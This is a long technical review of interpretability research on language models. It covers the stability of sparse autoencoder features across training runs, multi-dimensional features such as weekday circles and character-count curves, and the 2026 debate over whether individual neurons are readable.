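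One way to test whether SAEs find a fixed list of features is to train the same SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents appeared under both seeds. They found similar disagreement in three language models and on two datasets. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of breaking up the activations, not a full list of what the model uses.

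Leask and colleagues got a much higher figure. When they trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different seeds, 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. The dictionaries in the Llama experiment were over 40 times larger, which may explain much of the gap, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Paulo and Belrose found that the training method also matters, since TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

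High agreement between runs can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe work by Brzozowski and Chung (2026) on archetypal SAEs, a design with a reputation for stability. Every run had started from the same directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. When the runs started from different directions, the design had no stability advantage.

The disagreement matters less if the latents that fail to reappear have little effect. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one appears in an independent run. Latents with high probabilities accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly fired on rare surface details of the text.

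The unstable latents weren't just noise, because different runs placed them in the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space but chose different directions within those regions. Similarly, two people can describe the same position on a map with different numbers, one using its distance north and east and the other its distance north-east and south-east, and either description converts exactly into the other. On this account, the region is a property of the model, while the particular latents inside it depend partly on the random seed. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary can also work well without its features being reproducible.

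### Random controls

A more damaging possibility is that an SAE would produce readable latents from almost anything. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The latents received about the same automated interpretability scores as latents from trained networks.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes along which token it is reading, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on "short", and a person or a language model can easily describe it. The description is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned in training. The experiment is therefore a reason not to treat interpretability scores as evidence that an SAE has found learned features, but it doesn't show that SAEs on trained networks find only latents of this kind.

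Shi and colleagues cite an earlier warning from a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its final layer and found a pattern in 80% of cases. They also found one in 82% of cases for random directions in the activation space, but in only 14% for sentences picked at random. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction will have something in common.

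Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these came close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. Fully trained SAEs did better on some tests, including one that measured control over a specific task using only a few latents. Such tests deserve more weight than a readable description of a latent because they are harder to pass by accident.

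### Attempts to repair the method

If absorption and hedging come from the training objective, a different objective might remove them. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, use nested groups of latents, from the first few up to the full dictionary. Each group must reconstruct the activations on its own, and training minimizes the sum of the groups' losses.

This means that absorption increases the error. Suppose the innermost group contains only the S latent. If that latent doesn't fire on "short", the group misses the whole vector there, and its average error in the example above is 0.20. If the latent fires, the error is 0.10. But an innermost group with one latent is also an undersized dictionary, which causes hedging, so training will tilt the latent towards "short" and bring the error down to 0.07. Chanin and colleagues therefore say that Matryoshka SAEs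 trade absorption for hedging.

Hedging and absorption push the encoder in opposite directions, since hedging adds some of the narrow feature to the general latent and absorption subtracts it. Giving a Matryoshka SAE's inner groups less weight in the loss can make the two effects roughly cancel. In a toy model with one general and three narrow features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each group about three quarters as much as the next larger one beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. However, no single weight balances every pair of features.

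Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each narrow latent can have a general latent as its parent, and a child can fire only if its parent fires. If the "short" latent is a child of the "starts with S" latent, then "starts with S" must be active whenever "short" is. During training, the method periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents with more error left to explain.

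Cao and colleagues also found that earlier ways of identifying parent and child latents were unreliable. Researchers had treated one latent as the child of another if it fired only when the other did. By that standard, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was faintly active on those words too. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

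In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs avoided splitting and absorption about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. However, they had many dead latents, which never fire. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the rigid structure and doubt that a better way of assigning children would fix it.

The method of Jin and colleagues keeps the flat list of latents but adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch. In a batch of ten inputs with the table's proportions, one is "short" and three are other S-words. The separate latents score 2 and 1, for a total of 3. The merged code scores √3 and √2, about 3.15 in total. So the batch penalty favours the separate code, whereas the ordinary penalty favoured the merged one. To avoid merging unrelated latents, the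 method applies the penalty only to pairs with similar decoder directions.

The argument holds under a certain condition. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs of latents showing absorption, and 88.1% met it. On Gemma 2 2B, their SAEs had the least splitting and absorption of any that preserved reconstruction quality. Matryoshka SAEs had even less, but their reconstructions were worse. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty could also suppress distinct features that happen to have similar directions.

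These repairs make the S latent more trustworthy, but they don't restore the idea of one fixed list, because each adds an assumption about how features are organised. For example, Shi and colleagues note that the nesting in Matryoshka SAEs imposes a hierarchy in advance, which doesn't show that the model uses it. A later section covers whether better latents also make SAEs more useful on practical tasks.

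### Can different dictionaries contain the same information?

Counting how many latents reappear requires a way to tell when two latents are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show that comparing latents by their decoder directions, by the inputs on which they fire, or by their effects on the model's output can give completely different results. They prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. A figure such as Leask and colleagues' 94%, which relies on decoder directions, could therefore be much higher or lower under another comparison.

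Their own method compares two dictionaries without forcing latents into pairs. It gives each latent a mass equal to its average squared activation, then moves all the mass from one dictionary to the other so that the total distance, weighted by mass, is as small as possible. The distance is zero between latents whose activations are always proportional and greatest between latents that never fire together.

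For the two codes in the table, the method moves three quarters of the complete S latent's mass to the S latent with the hole. The remaining quarter goes to the merged latent, along with all the mass of the separate "short" latent. The transfer shows how the two codes divide the same information differently, which a count of matching latents would register only as a disagreement. When a latent splits, its mass similarly spreads over several narrower latents.

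Real dictionaries match each other less neatly. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs from different seeds on a tiny model that writes children's stories. All five reconstructed the model's activations about equally well, leaving 14% to 15% of the variance unexplained. In one pair, each SAE had a latent whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second latent's mass. So the second latent covered almost everything the first did, and a good deal more.

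They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small and two other small models, using dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. The strongest latents, which together held half of the mass, accounted for 16% to 29% of the mismatch between seeds, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the mass, accounted for 28% to 40%. This fits well with the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues, who used a different method, that dictionaries tend to share the latents that matter most for reconstruction.

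Dictionaries that differ latent by latent can still share much of their content, but that doesn't mean they support the same explanations. Suvorikova and colleagues note that a large transferred share doesn't establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally. The shares also vary with the text and with a setting that controls how sharply the method matches latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both human concepts and latents as sets of inputs, and shows that one concept may need several latents while one latent serves several concepts. There may therefore be no better unit to find among single latents. For now, a researcher who retrains a dictionary can expect to find most of the strong latents again, but will have to check every label before reusing it.

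## Are features single directions?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed on the assumption that each feature has one fixed direction, with a length that grows as the feature gets stronger. Each latent has only one decoder direction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a feature with two or more dimensions. Different training runs might divide such a feature among latents in different ways, which could explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries.

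### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for multi-dimensional features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones, they call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. A circle can't be split in either way, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

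"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, three of the groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, all in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

A model can have such a circle without making good use of it. GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" right. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, so Engels and colleagues tested those two models:

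1. Find the plane in which the activations for the seven days form a circle.
2. On a prompt about Monday, move the activation's position in that plane to where, say, Friday belongs.
3. Replace the rest of that activation with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday remains in it.
4. See how far the model's answer moves towards the one that would be right for Friday.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation from a Friday prompt, so the plane carries nearly all the information the model needs about the starting day. But this doesn't show that the model adds days by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August using ordinary addition (8 + 6 = 14), then converts 14 to February.

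It's also unclear whether the positions between two days mean anything, though two results suggest that the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reported that distances along a curve fitted through the activations match distances between the model's outputs.

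Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the ring at a steady speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by at most about a minute. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

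If this is right, seven latents describe the weekdays reasonably well, although a plain list of latents would leave out the order of the days. But weekdays were likely to look discrete anyway because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

### How a model knows when to break a line

The number of characters in a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths, so it has to learn to count characters. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", won't fit, so the model should start a new line.

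In a dictionary of ten million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that respond to overlapping ranges of the character count. One, for example, fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. They also computed the average activation for each count from 1 to 150. These averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten latents lie along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents reproduce it closely.

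A single direction predicts the count well, but placing 150 positions along a straight line would require either very long vectors or gaps too small to distinguish reliably. A straight line would also make it hard for attention heads to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare two vectors by taking their dot product, which on a straight line just multiplies the count by the width. The result keeps growing as the count grows, with no peak when the line of text is nearly full.

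When counts and widths lie on a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of positions before comparing it with the other. As a simplification, suppose a count of i lies at 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, each count best matches the width that is five larger.

The real heads do something similar in more dimensions. The token for the previous line break represents the line width on a separate curve. In the residual stream, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 means they point the same way. One head's weights transform these vectors so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break as the current line fills up.

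One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions containing the count from one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break, and changed little otherwise. Removing the dimensions for the remaining space had the same selective effect. When they replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt with the average activation for other counts, the model changed its line-break prediction to match the new count.

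The researchers had also noticed that some counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes. As they expected, inserting it into the ordinary prose of the "aluminum" prompt disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects. A successful prediction about an unusual input is better evidence of understanding than a good fit to the original examples. Still, the account leaves out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words made of several tokens.

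Llama 3.1 8B also represents the character count on a helix. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how much this curve matters by training the model to bring the helix closer to an ideal shape, without training it on where lines should break. The model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the right answers reduced it to 4.6.

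In a similar experiment on month arithmetic, training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved geometry into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Most of the gain must have depended on other changes the training caused, which a researcher who described only the geometry would miss.

### Why a curve can use up endless latents

Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has k latents whose directions are equally spaced around it. If only the nearest latent fires, reconstruction is worst for a point halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of π/k from each. Even at the latent's best activation, the squared error there is sin²(π/k), which falls by about three quarters each time k doubles.

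An SAE can also let the two nearest latents share each point. Four latents are then enough to reproduce the whole circle exactly, but the sparsity penalty still rewards adding more:

| Latents on the circle | Worst squared error, one latent active | Average total activity, two latents sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 0.002 | 1.001 |

Enlarging a dictionary always brings some gain, but the gains soon become tiny. So when a larger dictionary splits latents, it may sometimes be cutting a curve into smaller pieces without finding anything new.

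Latents used to represent a curved feature aren't available for other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled how training divides a fixed number of latents among features. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curved feature represented by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, common curved features take up more and more of the latents as the dictionary grows, and the share that finds new features shrinks towards zero. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

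It is unclear whether this happens in real models. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments on artificial curves, SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents when the feature's strength varied as well as its position, and used only about two latents per dimension. The circles in GPT-2 do vary in strength, so SAEs trained on real models may avoid the problem. Gurnee and colleagues also found similar character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, with only some splitting. The simulation is best read as a warning about what the training objective allows.

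An SAE could represent a curve with one small group of latents used for every point, or with separate latents for each stretch. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that SAEs often mix the two, with some latents responding to narrow ranges and others duplicating one another. This would help explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds differ, since a circle can be divided in many equally good ways. It would also explain why changing one latent often steers a model badly, because the change can push the activation off the curve.

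### What SAEs leave out

Every SAE leaves some of the activation unexplained, and this error has structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error. They suggest this part includes ordinary features the SAE hasn't learned yet. The nonlinear remainder stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

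The remainder matters, since it accounted for about as much of the damage to the model's predictions as its size would suggest. A better method of choosing which latents to activate hardly reduced it. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of it. Curved features might account for some of the rest, but the experiments don't show this, and most of the remainder is still unexplained. If it does stay constant, larger dictionaries will never remove it.

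Training a separate dictionary for each layer can also duplicate features, because the residual stream carries what the model writes in one layer forward to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a dictionary in which one latent can describe activations in several layers. Even so, a model may build a feature across several heads and layers, as Haiku does with the character count. The important heads in the first layer each write the count along nearly a straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added together. Heads in the second layer then make the estimate more accurate.

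A direction's effect also depends on which later parts of the model use it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both seem to represent green, judging by the text that activates them. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other did not change that answer. The second feeds into later latents for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

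### One curve or many latents?

This makes features harder to find. Researchers who had hoped to list directions may also have to look for circles, helices and shapes nobody has thought of, some of them spread over several layers. But geometry can also shorten an explanation. The comparison between character count and line width can be described as a table of connections between two families of latents, or more briefly as a rotation of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the first description a "complexity tax". At least in this case, much of the apparent complexity came from the dictionary rather than the model.

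But they needed the dictionary to find the curve. Their first attempt without it made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately. Once they knew which quantities to look for, they could average the activations for each value. That is easy for a count but much harder for a concept with no obvious scale. They had to describe the parts of the task that depend on meaning using latents alone.

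Bhalla and colleagues tried to automate the step from latents to curves by grouping latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. The method recovered the known shapes in artificial data and found both familiar and new curves in a language model. They consider it unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing, but they think it is the best option until better dictionaries exist. Nobody knows how much of a model the method could simplify. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and found few readable circles, but they couldn't tell whether their method had missed others or few exist.

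## Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to dictionaries, and later to curves, because most single neurons seemed to make no sense. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had been wrong about the neurons. He had helped spread the older view by co-authoring "Zoom In" and starting OpenAI's 2023 project to explain every neuron in GPT-2. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

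He makes two claims that rest on quite different evidence. The first is that researchers misread the image-model examples that first made superposition persuasive. The second is that most neurons in today's language models have a function someone can describe briefly, so researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second one to untangle it.

### The cat and car neuron again

Olah and colleagues had looked for a property that cats and cars share and found none. Cammarata says they share a V shape. As the Chinese technology site Leiphone recounts in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats also excite the neuron. Round things, such as balls and wheels, inhibit it.

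Cammarata attributes the mistake to how the original pictures were made. Researchers adjusted an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs, this search tended to add whiskers and fur that weren't needed to activate the neuron. His newer method keeps the search close to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and it also searches for whatever inhibits the neuron most. The flames and the water are the most convincing part of the rereading, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars separately would have had no reason to expect them.

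The other famous example was the car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. This would be superposition only if a later neuron recovered the car feature from the mixture, and Cammarata reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front fits that description, and the circuits for cars and for dogs both use the information later on. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other in print. The toy models still show that superposition can benefit a network, but they can't show that a real network uses it.

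### Retraining the old image model

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a new version of the same size on the same data, but added ordinary later design improvements that help deep layers learn. In that version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He thinks faults in the old design overloaded its later layers, and that weak tools made them look even less interpretable than they were.

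Cammarata changed the network as well as the tools, so this result is weaker evidence about the old network than it seems. When he retrains the original design, its deep layers are still messy, although he thinks the mess is fairly harmless. But the experiment does show that a network of that size can do the task with readable neurons, which many researchers had doubted.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one has several for particular kinds. Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer containing curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No residual stream bypasses this layer, so information can't take another route. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, each of the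 ten should have responded to a jumble of features. Instead they became broader, and one merged ten curve detectors that had differed only in angle.

Squeezing a layer full of rare features would be a harder test, because features in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues overlapped only when they were sparse. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, so even someone who believes in superposition wouldn't expect much of it in this layer.

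### Neurons that grow like branches

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to several things. He attributes this to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something more distantly related. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an image example that Leiphone relays, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

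Under superposition, a network can combine any features that rarely occur together, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from a neuron's particular mixture. If neurons instead grow by recursive generalization, each step in that growth has a reason, which a researcher could find by checking copies of the model saved during training. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and has seen the pattern everywhere he has looked.

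However, enough small steps can connect almost anything to anything. A person who knows only that a neuron started with rapeseed flowers would not guess broccoli, so its description still needs both entries, even if the steps between them are sensible. It would help to know whether independent judges find the real chains more natural than chains invented to connect randomly chosen pairs.

### What the 90% counts

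From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. He estimates that around 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models are slightly more elaborate than the simple kind described earlier. Each computes two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, a gate g and a second sum u, and combines them:

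a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The neuron then adds a times a fixed output vector, w, to the stream. SiLU barely changes large positive numbers and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron does much at all, and the sign of u controls which way it pushes:

| Gate g | Second sum u | Activation a | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
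| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | strong push along w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | strong push along −w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | very little |

The two strong pushes can happen on quite different inputs, so it makes sense to describe them separately. Describing them separately also makes the count more favourable, because a neuron with one clear job at each pole counts as two clean poles, while an older study might have recorded it as one neuron with two jobs.

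The figure also depends on several other choices, which Cammarata explains in a long note. The most important is how weak an activation to include. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Researchers can also define "weak" in different ways. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and it passes 5 on one token in a million and 1 on one token in a thousand. Someone who reads everything above half the maximum sees a few very similar passages, while someone who reads the top tenth of a percent sees a thousand times as many, most with weak activations.

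Other choices are less obvious, such as whether to count the same idiom in two languages as one thing or two, which is partly a matter of taste. Errors in the tools can also make neurons look more arbitrary than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only earlier text. In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting strong activations. He would rather not have given a single score, but early reviewers wanted a rough number.

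The models, the tools and the question have all changed since 2023, so the difference between 90% and that year's ratings doesn't show progress in understanding. For the 2023 ratings, Bricken and colleagues used a tiny model and deliberately sampled weak activations as well as strong ones.

### Does the model need the weak activations?

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they do little. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published in November with Cammarata among the authors. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

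On each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6%. That is a small increase in loss for removing so much, although an average can hide larger increases on a few tokens. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

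Tigges and colleagues then asked what the strong activations are for. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped firings with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Defining a neuron's job by its connections is sensible, since a feature should be something the network uses. But it means that two kinds of text that look unrelated can count as one job if the network processes them through the same connections.

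AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. Another model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
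3. A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results because, as Bricken and colleagues said of the GPT-4 explanations, it's easy to tell the text that most activates a neuron from random text. The simulation is a better test because it measures effects on the model, and the new text is better still because nobody chose the description to fit it. But text that activates a neuron doesn't show which other inputs would also activate it, and Tigges and colleagues themselves say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

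### Reading what a neuron writes

Others had returned to neurons before Goodfire. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear cases of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. In November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Sparsity had been one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders. They also built a method for tracing circuits through neurons alone.

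The most useful independent check came from Anthropic, whose researchers had done more than anyone to develop the case for superposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its effect on the output is easier to interpret. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, which fits because the tool is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention the name.

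Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with a method called the J-lens. It nudges the residual stream at a given layer, averages the effect on the model's final state over many prompts, and translates the result into tokens that become more or less likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

Researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds widely, they won't need a new vocabulary for every layer. Facts were more spread out, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to that fact.

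The 1% figure is impressive, but it measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. Even if we know that a neuron adds "John," we can't predict what the model will do without knowing when the neuron fires. The J-lens also averages over prompts, so it may miss an effect that an output has only in certain contexts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons for safety tasks without training anything new. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

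### More neurons for every token

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss.

In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose steeply:

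| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100 times | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23 times | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7 times | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4 times | 1.4 times |

In this table, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the model does, which is encouraging for anyone who expected complexity to rise sharply. But following a prediction from start to finish still means reading more neurons in every larger model, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far more than anyone can check by hand.

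inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept leaves out a shared expert that processes every token and that they did not prune. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks all the active neurons together instead, 12% are enough.

A more serious worry is that if the router sends an expert only tokens of a certain kind, that expert's neurons will look selective even if they would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less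 on the token's identity.

Sorting may be legitimate, though, because the router is part of the model and the neurons receive only what it sends them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens as each token goes to a smaller share of the experts. This fits poorly with Cammarata's impression that the two kinds of model are about equally readable. It doesn't affect his 90% estimate or the "John" neuron, since Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B are both dense.

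### The critics

The essay attracted a lot of attention, and some researchers thought it was far too hopeful. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports three criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is mostly a hunch and doesn't make the hard problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that nobody understands even 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public too optimistic a picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

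Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's first point was fairer in October than it is now, because the two November studies tested parts of the hunch and mostly supported them. Hilton's figure is harder to compare with Cammarata's, because Hilton estimates how much of a model's working anyone understands, while Cammarata counts the neurons that someone could describe. Both could be roughly right, since a researcher might label every neuron in a model accurately and still be unable to say why the model refused one request and accepted another.

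testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to the choice of text. Researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer models partly in order to foresee bad behaviour in situations nobody had tested. A neuron may look simple on ordinary text and do something else on an unusual prompt, and the unusual prompts are the ones that matter most for safety. Goodfire's rare tornado mode is a harmless example of what a smaller collection of text might have missed.

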